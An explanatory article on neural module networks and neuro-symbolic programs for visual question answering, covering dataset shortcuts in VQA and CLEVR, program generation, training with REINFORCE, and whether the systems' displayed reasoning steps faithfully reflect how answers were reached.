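# Neural module networks and neuro-symbolic programs for visual reasoning: were their steps what they seemed?

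## Answering questions about pictures in visible steps

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image, such as "How many zebras are there?" Most VQA systems are neural networks that take in the image and the question and return an answer, with no intermediate steps that a person could read. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups instead built systems that turned the question into a short program of named operations, such as "find the cubes", "keep the red ones" and "count", and then ran the program on the image. Neural module networks, introduced in 2016, use a small neural network for each operation. Neuro-symbolic systems use neural networks to recognize the objects and ordinary symbolic code to reason about them. Both designs can display their steps beside the answer, and these steps seem to show how the system reached it.

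A system can answer correctly even if its steps don't do what their names describe. On the early VQA data, a system could sometimes answer correctly without even using the picture.

### Guessing without looking

The best-known early collection of questions is the VQA dataset, introduced in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs, and ten other workers answered each question. An answer scores min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of those ten people who gave it, so an answer given by at least three of them gets full marks.

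People who saw the photograph scored 83.30% on this measure, and people who saw only the question scored 40.81%. A neural network that received only the question scored 50.39%, and the best network that also received the picture scored 57.75%, though the networks and the people faced different portions of the test data. Adding the picture therefore raised accuracy by about seven points for the network and more than forty for people. On questions beginning "How many", the network's accuracy fell from 43.78% with the question alone to 40.33% with the picture added. The question-only network could score higher than people who saw only the question because it had trained on the dataset's answers and learned which answer usually follows which opening words.

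*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how often such habits give the right answer. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that start "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts "Do you see a" scores 87%. Part of the cause is that the question writers were looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one.

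Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by pairing photographs. For each question, workers searched 24 similar images for one where the same question had a different answer. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, fell from 60.36% accuracy to 54.22% on the paired data. Pairing reduced guessing but didn't end it, since a question-only network trained on the new set still scored 43.01%. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) found similar guessing, with models often reaching an answer after half the question and keeping it when the image changed. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) re-split the data so that the most common answer to a type of question differed between training and test ("tennis" in one, "skiing" in the other), and every existing model it tested was considerably less accurate on the new split.

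Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on the questions from six current benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that is luck, because the ratio isn't corrected for chance. But *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks individually and removed 40.7% of them as answerable from the text.

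### CLEVR

One response to guessing was to generate the questions and pictures by computer. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) released 100,000 scenes, with 70,000 of them and 699,989 questions set aside for training. Each scene holds three to ten objects, and each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, in shiny metal or matte rubber and one of eight colours.

CLEVR's question generator builds a program first and then turns it into an English question. It picks one of 90 question families, each with a program template and about four wordings. It fills the blanks with values such as "red" or "left", runs the program on the scene's list of objects to get the answer, and then produces the English sentence. It discards questions with no definite answer and questions with unnecessary details, such as "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the scene has only one cube.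 It also samples questions so that each answer within a family appears about equally often.

These measures worked fairly well. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network given only the question scored 47.0% on CLEVR, against 92.6% for people on a sample of 5,500 questions. The network's score mostly reflects short lists of possible answers. Many questions take yes or no, and size and material have two values each. On colour, which has eight values, it got 12.2%, about what guessing would give. It beat chance on some comparisons of number (73.2% on "fewer than" questions), probably because a longer description tends to pick out fewer objects.

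CLEVR appealed to people building systems that work in steps because of its annotation. Every training question came with its correct program, so researchers could train a program generator (the part that turns a question into a program) on known programs and check what it produced. Every training scene came with a complete list of its objects, so they could also compute the correct output of each intermediate step. Photographs came without these programs or complete lists. Standard networks also left plenty of room for improvement, since even the best of them in the 2016 tests did no better than chance when asked whether two objects shared a size, colour, material or shape. Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR was not a goal in itself, because a hand-built system with knowledge of this small world might do well on it and fail on real images.

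A variant of CLEVR, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), tests systems on new combinations of shape and colour. It splits the eight colours into two palettes, the first with gray, blue, brown and yellow and the second with red, green, purple and cyan. In Condition A, cubes take colours from the first palette and cylinders from the second. In Condition B, the two shapes swap palettes. Spheres can be any colour in both. Systems are trained on A and tested on both conditions, so red cubes first appear in B, although the training images include many cubes and many red objects. For the best standard network in 2016, accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in A to 51% in B. Johnson and colleagues suggested in a 2017 paper that when a model never sees a red cube, nothing in its training pushes it to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape.

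### One question, worked by hand

An example from the CLEVR paper is small enough to follow completely. The scene holds three objects: a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder in the middle and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program is

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

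and it runs from the inside out. The last column below lists the objects from front to back and puts a 1 beside each object that the step selects.

| Step | Correct output | Front cube, cylinder, back cube |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | all three objects | 1, 1, 1 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | a set holding the gray cylinder | 0, 1, 0 |
| `unique` | the gray cylinder, as a single object | 0, 1, 0 |
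| `relate[behind]` | a set holding the large brown cube | 0, 0, 1 |
| `filter_shape[cube]` | the same set | 0, 0, 1 |
| `unique` | the large brown cube, as a single object | 0, 0, 1 |
| `query_color` | "brown" | none: the output is a word |

The whole nested expression is the program, and the executor is the part of a system that runs it and returns "brown". CLEVR's own executor is ordinary code working on the true list of objects, so its steps are correct by construction. For example, one object is defined as "behind" another if its position on the ground is further along the camera's line of sight.

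A system that starts from the image has no such list. An image network first turns the picture into a feature map, a grid with one vector of numbers for each region. In the 2017 system of Johnson and colleagues, the grid is 14 by 14 and each region gets 128 numbers, for a total of 25,088, none with a human-readable label. A module is a small neural network, or a fixed operation, that stands in for one function in the program, such as `filter_shape[cylinder]`. The executor connects the modules in the order given by the program. The rows of zeros and ones in the table are attention masks. A mask has one number for each object, or for each region of the grid, that shows how strongly a step selects it. A trained module would produce values such as 0.93 and 0.04 in place of 1 and 0. A mask over the 14 by 14 grid has only 196 numbers, and a person can lay it over the picture to see which regions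 the step selected.

The CLEVR paper uses this question because a system can answer it correctly without following every step. Both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored "behind the cylinder" and reported the colour of any cube would be right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that still gives the correct answer the *effective question*. Here it has four functions, while the full program has seven. Across the dataset, the standard networks' accuracy on questions about an object's attributes appeared unrelated to the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question grew longer. Even on CLEVR, a correct answer to a seven-step question may therefore be evidence about only four of the steps.

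### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately describe the process that produced the answer. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, in the tests by Asadi and colleagues, models supported their answers with fluent, detailed descriptions of images that nobody had supplied.

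A program printed beside an answer seems plausible almost automatically because its operations have English names, but that plausibility guarantees little. In an invented example, a photograph shows two black dogs and one white dog, and the question is "How many black dogs are there?" The program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, and the white dog is last in the list of masks.

| Step | Output that fits the name | Output of a faulty system |
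|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| `filter[black]` | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| `count` | 2 | 2 |

In the faulty system, the module called `find[dogs]` finds only black dogs, and `filter[black]` passes on whatever it receives. The final answer is still right, so training on final answers only (end-task supervision) does not correct either module on this example. But when the question is "How many dogs are there?", the program `count(find[dogs])` returns 2 instead of 3. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows a trained network with the same fault. Its `find[dogs]` module missed a dog because it had absorbed the filtering step, but the network's final answer was correct. The paper then measures how far modules' behaviour on photographs differs from what their names suggest.

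Jacovi and Goldberg use the distinction to argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should be verified like any other. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be strictly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They therefore propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, and whether that is enough to be useful.

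One of their rules is hard to apply to module networks. They advise against using human-made labels to test faithfulness, because such labels record what people think a model ought to do and so shift the test towards plausibility. Yet Subramanian and colleagues test *module-wise faithfulness*, the degree to which each module's output matches its name, by comparing those outputs with boxes that people drew around the right objects. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a displayed step explains an answer only if the later steps actually used the displayed mask and the mask shows what the step's name describes. The faulty system above meets only the first condition. Human labels can fairly test the second, since "dogs" is a human word, but not the first, which depends on how the system's parts connect.

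The worth of a visible program therefore depends on four questions, and the systems built from 2016 onwards differ on all of them.

If the program came from the dataset's annotations or from hand-written rules, a sensible sequence of steps reflects the work of the people who wrote them and is weak evidence about what the system learned.

If a module passes on a mask over three objects, a reader can check it at a glance. But if it passes on a full feature map, that map can contain almost any information, including the result of a step that should come later.

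Information might reach the answer without passing through the visible steps. For example, a counting module might receive the image features again along with the mask. A language network might also have already blended the rest of the question into the vector for "dogs", so that `find[dogs]` has "black" available to it from the start.

Final accuracy is no substitute for measuring the steps themselves, as the example with the dogs shows, and neither are a few well-chosen pictures of masks. Yet according to Subramanian and colleagues, researchers before 2020 had mostly judged the outputs of individual modules by looking at examples.

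## Neural module networks built from a question's grammar, 2016

Jacob Andreas, Marcus Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell and Dan Klein, at the University of California, Berkeley, built the first module networks for VQA. They observed that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?", so a network that has learned to find dogs for one question should be able to find them for another. Earlier systems either put every question through the same network or translated each question into a logical formula and evaluated it on a symbolic description of the scene. The Berkeley group kept the structure of the formula but made each operation in it a small neural network.

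The system has two versions, with different module names and scores. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) called the five kinds of module `attend`, `re-attend`, `combine`, `classify` and `measure` in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. *Neural Module Networks* (2016), the version they presented at a computer vision conference, renames `attend` to `find`, `re-attend` to `transform` and `classify` to `describe`.

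### From a sentence to a program

The system first works on the question alone. The Stanford Parser, an existing tool that Andreas and colleagues didn't adjust for this task, identifies the grammatical relations between the words, such as which noun an adjective describes. It also reduces words to their base forms, so "kites" becomes "kite". The system then keeps only the words closely connected to the question word, dropping words such as "the". "What color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`, and a question asking whether any circle is beside a square becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

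Fixed rules turn this expression into a program, which the papers call a layout. A word with nothing nested inside it becomes an `attend` module. A word in the middle of the expression becomes `re-attend` if it takes one input and `combine` if it takes two. The outermost word becomes `measure` for a yes/no question and `classify` for any other. The truck question becomes `classify[color](attend[truck])`, where square brackets hold a module's word and parentheses hold its input.

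The system learns none of this. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, describes the rules as "ad hoc hand-written rules".

Andreas and colleagues read the first 50 parses in the VQA training set and judged that 80–90% of the questions about simple properties of objects were parsed correctly. Parses of more complicated questions tended to pick up irrelevant words. "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)` when it should have been `is(people, work)`, so no module in the resulting program had anything to do with work. They also found that simple expressions worked best on photographs, and the VQA programs never contain more than four modules. *Textually Enriched Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering* (2018) points out that converting a question this way destroys some of its information.

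### The five kinds of module

Three types of data move through the network: image features, attention masks and answers. The 2015 text is vague about how some modules work inside, but later descriptions of the 2016 version fill in the details. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (Pandhre and Sodhani, 2017) explains `combine`, and Feng's lecture slides, *Neural Module Networks*, explain `describe`.

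| 2015 name | 2016 name | Input | Output | Inner design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attend` | `find` | image features | mask | one weight vector per word, applied at every position |
| `re-attend` | `transform` | mask | mask | two fully connected layers, the first with 32 units |
| `combine` | `combine` | two masks | mask | a convolution layer and a nonlinearity |
| `classify` | `describe` | image features and mask | answer | an average of the features under the mask, then a fully connected layer |
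| `measure` | `measure` | mask | answer | a learned mapping from the mask alone |

The simplest module is `attend`. If *w*ₖ is the feature vector at position *k* and *u* is the weight vector for "truck", the mask's value at *k* is the dot product *u* · *w*ₖ. `re-attend` receives a mask but no image. Each of its outputs depends on every position in the incoming mask, so it can move the highlighted region upwards or to the left. The values in a mask don't have to add up to a fixed total, so three circles can produce a mask with a larger total than one circle, and `measure` can use the difference to count objects or check whether any are present.

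These modules are easier to check than many later ones because little information passes between them. Most pass on only a mask, and `attend[truck]` receives no word of the question except "truck". *Learning to Reason* (2017), a successor with a learned program generator, notes that in the earlier system `describe['shape']` and `describe['where']` are separate modules with separate parameters. Neither module can use the rest of the question.

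### "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

This question is the standard example for the system. Its program is

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

and it uses five modules of four kinds. The fifth kind, `classify`, would replace `measure` at the end if the question were about, say, a colour. In an invented picture with three rows and three columns, a red square sits in the top left corner, a blue circle directly beneath it, and a red triangle in the bottom right corner. The correct masks, written row by row, are as follows.

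| Step | Correct output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `attend[red]` | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 1 | the square and the triangle |
| `attend[circle]` | 0 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 | the circle |
| `re-attend[above]` | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | the place above the circle |
| `combine[and]` | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | red and above the circle |
| `measure[is]` | "yes" | the last mask isn't empty |

The word "shape" has no module of its own because anything red in these pictures is a shape. In a trained network, the computation stays continuous until the final choice of an answer.

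### What makes `attend[cat]` look for cats

The word in brackets, as in `combine[and]`, only determines which set of weights a module uses. Andreas and colleagues call these labels "a notational convenience". The module for "cat" doesn't start out as a cat detector and could in principle learn to detect couches or dogs. Likewise, `combine[and]` could learn to compute a union or a difference instead of an intersection. The modules learn only from end-task supervision, which adjusts all the modules in a question's network together.

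They argue that the names should still turn out to be accurate because questions share modules. Suppose `attend[circle]` learned to highlight the place above each circle, and `re-attend[above]` learned to leave its input unchanged. The two faults would cancel out, and the answer to the question about the red shape would still be correct. But "Is there a red circle?" uses `attend[circle]` without `re-attend[above]`, so the fault would produce wrong answers. Training on both questions pushes the two modules towards their ordinary meanings. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues write in slides for a talk, *Neural Module Networks*, "Module specialization is driven entirely by context".

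I think the argument is sound as far as it goes, but it only rules out faults that cost answers in training.

A module whose word is common and appears in many kinds of question has little freedom in what it learns to compute, but one whose word is rare or always appears beside the same other word has much more. The VQA training set produces 1,995 different modules, and Andreas and colleagues noted that training adjusted some of them much more often than others.

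Their direct evidence that the modules had specialized was a figure showing the masks of two sample networks, one for a photograph and one for the question about the red shape. They wrote that the colour detectors and the modules that move attention "behave as expected", but they didn't report how often the masks were right across a test set. Subramanian and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy on photographs in 2020.

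### SHAPES

Andreas and colleagues thought most questions about photographs were too simple to test composition, so they made SHAPES, a dataset of 244 yes-or-no questions and 15,616 images of coloured shapes in simple arrangements. Each question combines two to four attributes, object types or relationships. The questions need only eight different modules, combined into 164 programs of up to six modules each.

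In the 2015 text, the module network scored 90.6%. A baseline that processes the image and the question with a single network scored 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. The slides for *Neural Module Networks* add a stronger baseline, an attention network without named modules, which scored 76.5%, about 14 points below the module network.

A second experiment removed all the six-module questions from training. The network then scored 89.7% on those questions, compared with 85.2% when training included them. Its modules evidently still worked in longer programs than any used in training. This is better evidence of specialization than a displayed mask, because a module that worked only in the arrangements seen in training would probably have failed here. However, the test involved no new words, and the parser supplied the correct structure for the longer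 questions. The reported overall score of 90.8% also doesn't fit the scores by length. The table's other rows imply a mix of lengths that would give an overall score of about 93%.

### The question's second route to the answer

Besides the modules, the full system for photographs includes a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time and summarizes it as a vector. The LSTM receives the whole question and makes its own prediction of the answer without receiving the modules' masks. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, calls it a "blind LSTM model".

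Andreas and colleagues gave two reasons for adding the LSTM. First, the parser discards grammar that affects the answer. "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, but the answers should be "kite" and "kites". Second, the LSTM can supply a reasonable guess when the image is unclear, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear.

The LSTM is a *bypass*, a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the steps a reader can inspect. In the 2015 version, the system combines the two predictions using a geometric average whose weights vary with the question and image. Suppose the picture shows a black bear, and the modules correctly highlight it and give "black" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.4. The LSTM, whose only information is that the question is about a bear, gives "black" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. With equal weights, "black" gets √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈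 0.24 and "brown" gets √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60, so after rescaling the system answers "brown" with a probability of about 71%. The error comes from the LSTM's prediction, but a reader who sees the mask on the bear would conclude that the system looked in the right place and misjudged the colour.

An ablation, which removes part of a system to measure its contribution, shows how much the bypass mattered. These are the 2015 accuracies, in percent, on the VQA dataset's development test. The question-only scores come from earlier work.

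| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Modules only | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The modules alone, which were given the image, scored lower in every category than a network given only the question. Combining the two beat the question-only network by 12.7 points on "other" questions, which ask for things like objects and colours, and that gain must come largely from the image. On yes/no questions, the combination scored half a point lower than the question-only network. The system can still display masks for yes/no questions, but on average the words alone predicted the answers equally well.

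The three rows come from separately trained networks, so they don't show which part decided a particular answer. Training the modules and the LSTM together may also change what the modules learn, because there is less pressure on them to learn what the LSTM already supplies. Andreas and colleagues blamed the weak yes/no results on overfitting and suggested redesigning `measure`. They also listed wrong answers that were plausible in advance but unrelated to the image, such as placing a horse in a pen when it was in a barn. Guessing from the question alone would produce this sort of error.

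The 2016 version did better but made the bypass harder to see. According to Feng, it adds the LSTM's output to the final module's vector and passes the sum through another layer, which produces the answer. The 2015 design had two predictions that could be compared, but in this version the final module makes no prediction of its own. Pandhre and Sodhani report that it reached 58.6% on the development test with image features tuned on captions. Gupta (2017), in *Survey of Visual Question Answering*, lists its yes/no score as 81.2%. A stacked attention network, which attends to the image in repeated rounds without named modules or a parser, scored 58.7% overall. On photographs, the module structure therefore had no clear advantage in accuracy over a fixed network.

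### Choosing among candidate programs

The fixed rules give each question one program, and the system can't recover if that program is wrong. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) introduced a *dynamic* module network that chooses from several programs.

The system still runs the same parser first. It collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to a form of "be", and turns each into a fragment of a program. An ordinary noun becomes a `find` module, and a phrase such as "in Georgia" becomes a `relate` module on top of a module for "Georgia". The system then forms subsets of these fragments and joins the fragments in each subset with `and`. It can put either of two kinds of answering module on top, so each subset yields two candidate programs.

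A small network scores each candidate *z*ᵢ for a question *x*:

*s*(*z*ᵢ | *x*) = *a*ᵀ σ(*B h*(*x*) + *C f*(*z*ᵢ) + *d*)

Here *h*(*x*) is an LSTM's summary of the question, *f*(*z*ᵢ) lists the modules and words in the candidate, σ sets negative values to zero, and *a*, *B*, *C* and *d* are learned. The system converts the scores into probabilities, draws one candidate at random and runs it. Gradients can't pass through this discrete choice, so Andreas and colleagues used the reinforcement learning method REINFORCE. The reward is the log-probability that the assembled network gives to the correct answer. Over many questions, programs that make correct answers likely gain probability and the others lose it. Training doesn't require examples of correct programs, but it favours whichever program helps with the answer, which may not be the one that best matches the question's meaning.

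The modules changed too. `and` now multiplies its input masks position by position, so its design guarantees that it does what its name implies. All `find` modules share most of their weights and differ only in a vector for the word, so the modules for two synonyms can more easily behave alike. But `relate`, the successor to `re-attend`, uses the image features as well as the incoming mask, so it could more easily do part of another step's work.

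On VQA, the dynamic network scored 59.4% on the final test, against 58.7% for the fixed-rule system. The best results came from using only `find`, `and` and `describe`, with `and` joining at most two things, so the choice of programs was narrow. For "What is in the sheep's ear?", the network finds "sheep", finds "ear", multiplies the masks and describes what is there. It correctly answers "tag", although the program has no module for "in".

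The network kept the bypass, adding a learned function of the question summary to the modules' output, which, as Andreas and colleagues put it, "allows the question to influence the answer directly". Their evidence about individual steps was again a set of sample images. They observed that the masks tended to cover a broad window around the right object, and that this helped with questions like "Where is the cat?". `describe` receives only an average of the features under the mask, so `find[cat]` was more useful for such questions when its mask also covered some of the cat's surroundings, such as a sofa.

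The visible steps were most clearly useful on a task without pictures. GeoQA is a set of 263 examples with questions about United States geography, which the system answers from a database. The dynamic network scored 54.3%, compared with 51.7% with fixed programs. On a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", the scores were 42.9% and 35.7%. In their slides for *Learning to compose neural networks for question answering*, Andreas and colleagues traced individual errors to their causes. When asked "What are some beaches in Florida?", the network answered "yes" because it had chosen a program that checks whether something exists. When asked "What beach city is there in Florida?", it chose a suitable program, but the modules returned an empty set. The final answers alone wouldn't show that the first error calls for a better choice of program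 and the second for better modules.

Learning to choose among the parser's candidates helps only if one of them is good. When Johnson and colleagues tried this parser on CLEVR's longer questions, it often fell back on a default fragment, `(_what _thing)`, which ignores the question's structure. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the fragments mentioned the cylinder. The systems that followed in 2017 used a trained neural network to write the program instead.

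## Learning the program: two systems of 2017

The old parser had trouble with short CLEVR questions as well as long ones. Johnson and colleagues ran it on ten random CLEVR questions, and for four of them it returned only the default fragment, including "The tiny cube has what color?" For "Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things?" it returned `(is blue)`, `(is sphere)` and `(is (and blue sphere))`, which leaves out the green things and the comparison. The 2016 system could join fragments only with `and`, so none of its candidates could count two sets of objects and compare the totals.

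Two systems from 2017 each translated questions into programs with a sequence-to-sequence network. In such a network, an encoder turns the words of the question into vectors, and a decoder writes out the program one function at a time. This avoids grammar rules, which can fail, but it requires examples of questions paired with programs, and CLEVR had about 700,000 of these.

### End-to-End Module Networks

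*Learning to Reason*, by Ronghang Hu, Andreas, Rohrbach and others, presented End-to-End Module Networks. The program generator first learns to imitate expert programs, which on CLEVR are the dataset's own annotations. It then tries out its own programs, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that lead to good answers. Imitation gives the generator a sensible starting point, and reinforcement learning lets it depart from the expert programs where a different program answers better.

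The modules still pass attention masks to one another, but they receive their words in a new way. Instead of a separate module for each word, there is one `find` module, and the generator hands it a vector *c* that blends the words of the question:

*c* = Σₛ αₛ *h*ₛ

Here *h*ₛ is the vector for word *s*, and the attention weights αₛ add up to one. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, largely kept these modules in a later system that can learn without expert programs. They give the mask that `find` produces from an image's feature map *x* as

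mask = conv₂(conv₁(*x*) ⊙ *Wc*)

where conv₁ and conv₂ are learned filters, *W* is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If *c* mostly represents "circle", the multiplication strengthens the parts of the feature map that respond to circles.

The weights can, however, spread over several words. In "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the `find` step meant for the circle can also draw on "red" and "above", and the module that produces the answer also receives a blend of words. The computation behind a simple program can therefore use the whole question. This seems to have happened on SHAPES, where the system reached 96.19% accuracy after training on answers alone, compared with 90.6% for the 2015 network with its parser. Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, report that information leaked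 from question to answer through the attention, so that the programs "no longer carry the burden of explaining the observed answers".

Hu and colleagues report that the system reached 83.7% accuracy on CLEVR with expert programs, but *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) lists 88.8%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since it comes from the group that built the system. The higher one is probably a copying slip, because the same row also lists 88.8% for questions that compare attributes. The row's other scores are 68.5% for counting, 84.9% for comparing numbers, 85.7% for existence and 90.0% for asking about an attribute. These scores could average 88.8% only if CLEVR had hardly any counting questions.

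Without expert programs the system reached 69.0%, almost 15 points lower. This was also below the 73.2% of the best network without named steps in Johnson and colleagues' comparison, so on CLEVR the advantage of modules depended on somebody supplying the programs. On the photographs of the VQA dataset, the system scored 64.9%. The expert programs for that dataset came from a syntactic parser. The new system still learned from these programs but no longer needed the parser at test time.

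### A program generator and an execution engine

In Johnson and colleagues' system, only the program generator receives the question. The execution engine receives just the program and the image. This removes the LSTM bypass of the 2016 systems, so the question can affect the answer only through a program that a person can read.

The decoder has to write a tree as a single line, and it does so in prefix order, with each function before its inputs. Take the question "Are there more cubes than cylinders?", whose program is

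`greater_than(count(filter_shape[cube](scene)), count(filter_shape[cylinder](scene)))`

In prefix order this becomes the sequence `greater_than`, `count`, `filter_shape[cube]`, `scene`, `count`, `filter_shape[cylinder]`, `scene`. It needs no parentheses because every function takes a fixed number of inputs: two for `greater_than`, none for `scene` and one for the rest. The first `scene` completes a branch, so the `count` after it must begin the second input of `greater_than`.

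Every sequence yields a program that runs, because the system fills the gaps with `scene` if the decoder stops too early and discards any surplus if it writes too much. If the decoder stopped after the second `count`, for example, the repaired program would compare the number of cubes with the number of all objects, and the system would answer "no" with no sign of an error. A reader could still catch the error by comparing the program with the question.

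The execution engine has a module for each function, and apart from `scene` and the number of inputs, all the modules share one design. An image network trained on another task supplies the features, and a few further layers reduce them to the 14 by 14 map described earlier, whose 128 numbers per region are called channels. A module with one input is a *residual block*, which adds its input back to its result:

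*h*′ = ReLU(*h* + conv₂(ReLU(conv₁(*h*))))

*h* and *h*′ are the module's input and output feature maps, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A module with two inputs stacks them into 256 channels, reduces these to 128 and then applies the same kind of block. After the last module, a classifier turns the final map into an answer.

Because every module accepts and returns the same kind of map, any valid program makes a working network, and nobody has to design a module by hand for each function. But the results of the steps are unreadable. `count` returns another map of 25,088 values rather than a number, and `greater_than` has to extract the comparison from two such maps. `filter_shape[cylinder]` also returns a map rather than a set of cylinders. Since the block adds its input to its output, details of the cubes can pass through it and remain available to every later step.

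The modules in End-to-End Module Networks pass each other small masks that a person can inspect, but they also receive words in a way that is hard to control. Johnson and colleagues removed the word input but let the modules pass much more information to one another.

### REINFORCE and three stages of training

Training the program generator and the execution engine together from the start is difficult. The generator would have to write correct programs before the functions meant anything, and the modules would have to learn from programs that might not match the questions. According to Hu and colleagues, the system doesn't converge without expert programs. Johnson and colleagues therefore trained the system in three stages. First, they trained the generator on a small set of questions with correct programs. Then they froze it and trained the modules on all the questions, using the programs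 it predicted. Finally, they trained both parts together on images, questions and answers, with no correct programs.

The last stage uses REINFORCE, as the dynamic module network did. For each of *M* questions *x*ₘ, the generator draws a program *z*ₘ from its own probabilities *q*(*z* | *x*ₘ), and the modules run it. The parameters φ of the generator then move in the direction

(1/*M*) Σₘ (*r*ₘ − *b*) ∇φ log *q*(*z*ₘ | *x*ₘ)

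The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make the sampled program more likely. The reward *r*ₘ is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The baseline *b* is a moving average of recent rewards, with the weight of older rewards multiplied by 0.99 at each step. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimates less noisy. If the system has lately answered 80% of questions correctly, *b* is about −0.2. A program that leads to a correct answer then gets a weight of 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 and becomes slightly more likely, while one that leads to a wrong answer gets −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8 and becomes much less likely.

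The reward again depends only on the answer, so in the earlier scene with two brown cubes, a program that ignores "behind the cylinder" gets the same reward as the full program. Any preference for programs that match the question has to come from the annotated examples.

Relatively few examples were enough on CLEVR. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | All questions | Counting | "Fewer than" |
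|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the question only | 47.0 | 42.5 | 73.2 |
| Best network without programs | 73.2 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| Modules, 9,000 programs | 88.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 |
| Modules, 18,000 programs | 95.4 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Modules, 700,000 programs | 96.9 | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

With 18,000 programs, the system came within 1.5 points of the version trained on all the programs. It can't have done this by memorizing programs, because CLEVR contains about 450,000 different ones. With about 20,000 examples, the generator's programs were nearly always identical to the correct ones. The version trained on 9,000 programs is weaker than its overall score suggests, since on "fewer than" questions it did only three points better than a network that never received the image. Programs for these questions have two branches, so a generator with little training is probably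 more likely to get one wrong.

### Longer questions and questions from people

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the system could handle longer programs than those it had trained on. They called a question short if programs in its family had a mean length below 16 functions, and long otherwise. They trained a system only on short questions, and gave it correct programs for 25,000 of them according to the results table, or 18,000 according to the text. It scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones. The best network without programs scored 64.3% on the long ones.

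In this case, reading the program shows why the answer was wrong. One question was whether the matte blocks in front of a small yellow cylinder outnumbered the red rubber spheres to the left of a large red shiny cylinder. The correct program has 20 functions. The generator, which had evidently learned to write short programs, wrote one with 15 that left out the spheres and compared the blocks with the large red shiny cylinders.

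To check this, Johnson and colleagues froze the modules and used REINFORCE to train only the generator on short and long questions together, without giving it correct programs. Accuracy on long questions rose by 22.5 points to 77.8%. Since the modules were frozen, the gain must have come from better programs, and modules trained in short programs evidently worked in many longer ones. Accuracy was still 18 points lower on long questions than on short ones, and these figures don't show whether the remaining errors come from the generator or from modules that fail in long chains.

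CLEVR-Humans tested the system on freer language. Workers looked at CLEVR images and wrote questions that they thought a smart robot would find hard, with answers limited to those that occur in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and Johnson and colleagues dropped the questions that most of the three got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing. A system trained on CLEVR alone, with 18,000 programs, scored 54.0%. Further training of the generator on the new questions, again without correct programs, raised the score to 66.6%. The best network without programs went from 50.4% to 57.6%.

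Some of the resulting programs are good translations. For example, the generator learned to use the cube module for "box", a word that never appears in CLEVR's questions. Other programs only approximate the question, and some appear unrelated to it. "What color is the object with a unique shape?" has no correct program because no module identifies unique shapes, but the generator still outputs a program. Johnson and colleagues show examples of each kind but report only answer accuracy, so part of the 12.6-point gain may come from programs that produce correct answers without matching the question. A reader who knows the question can spot such a program, but only by translating the question independently.

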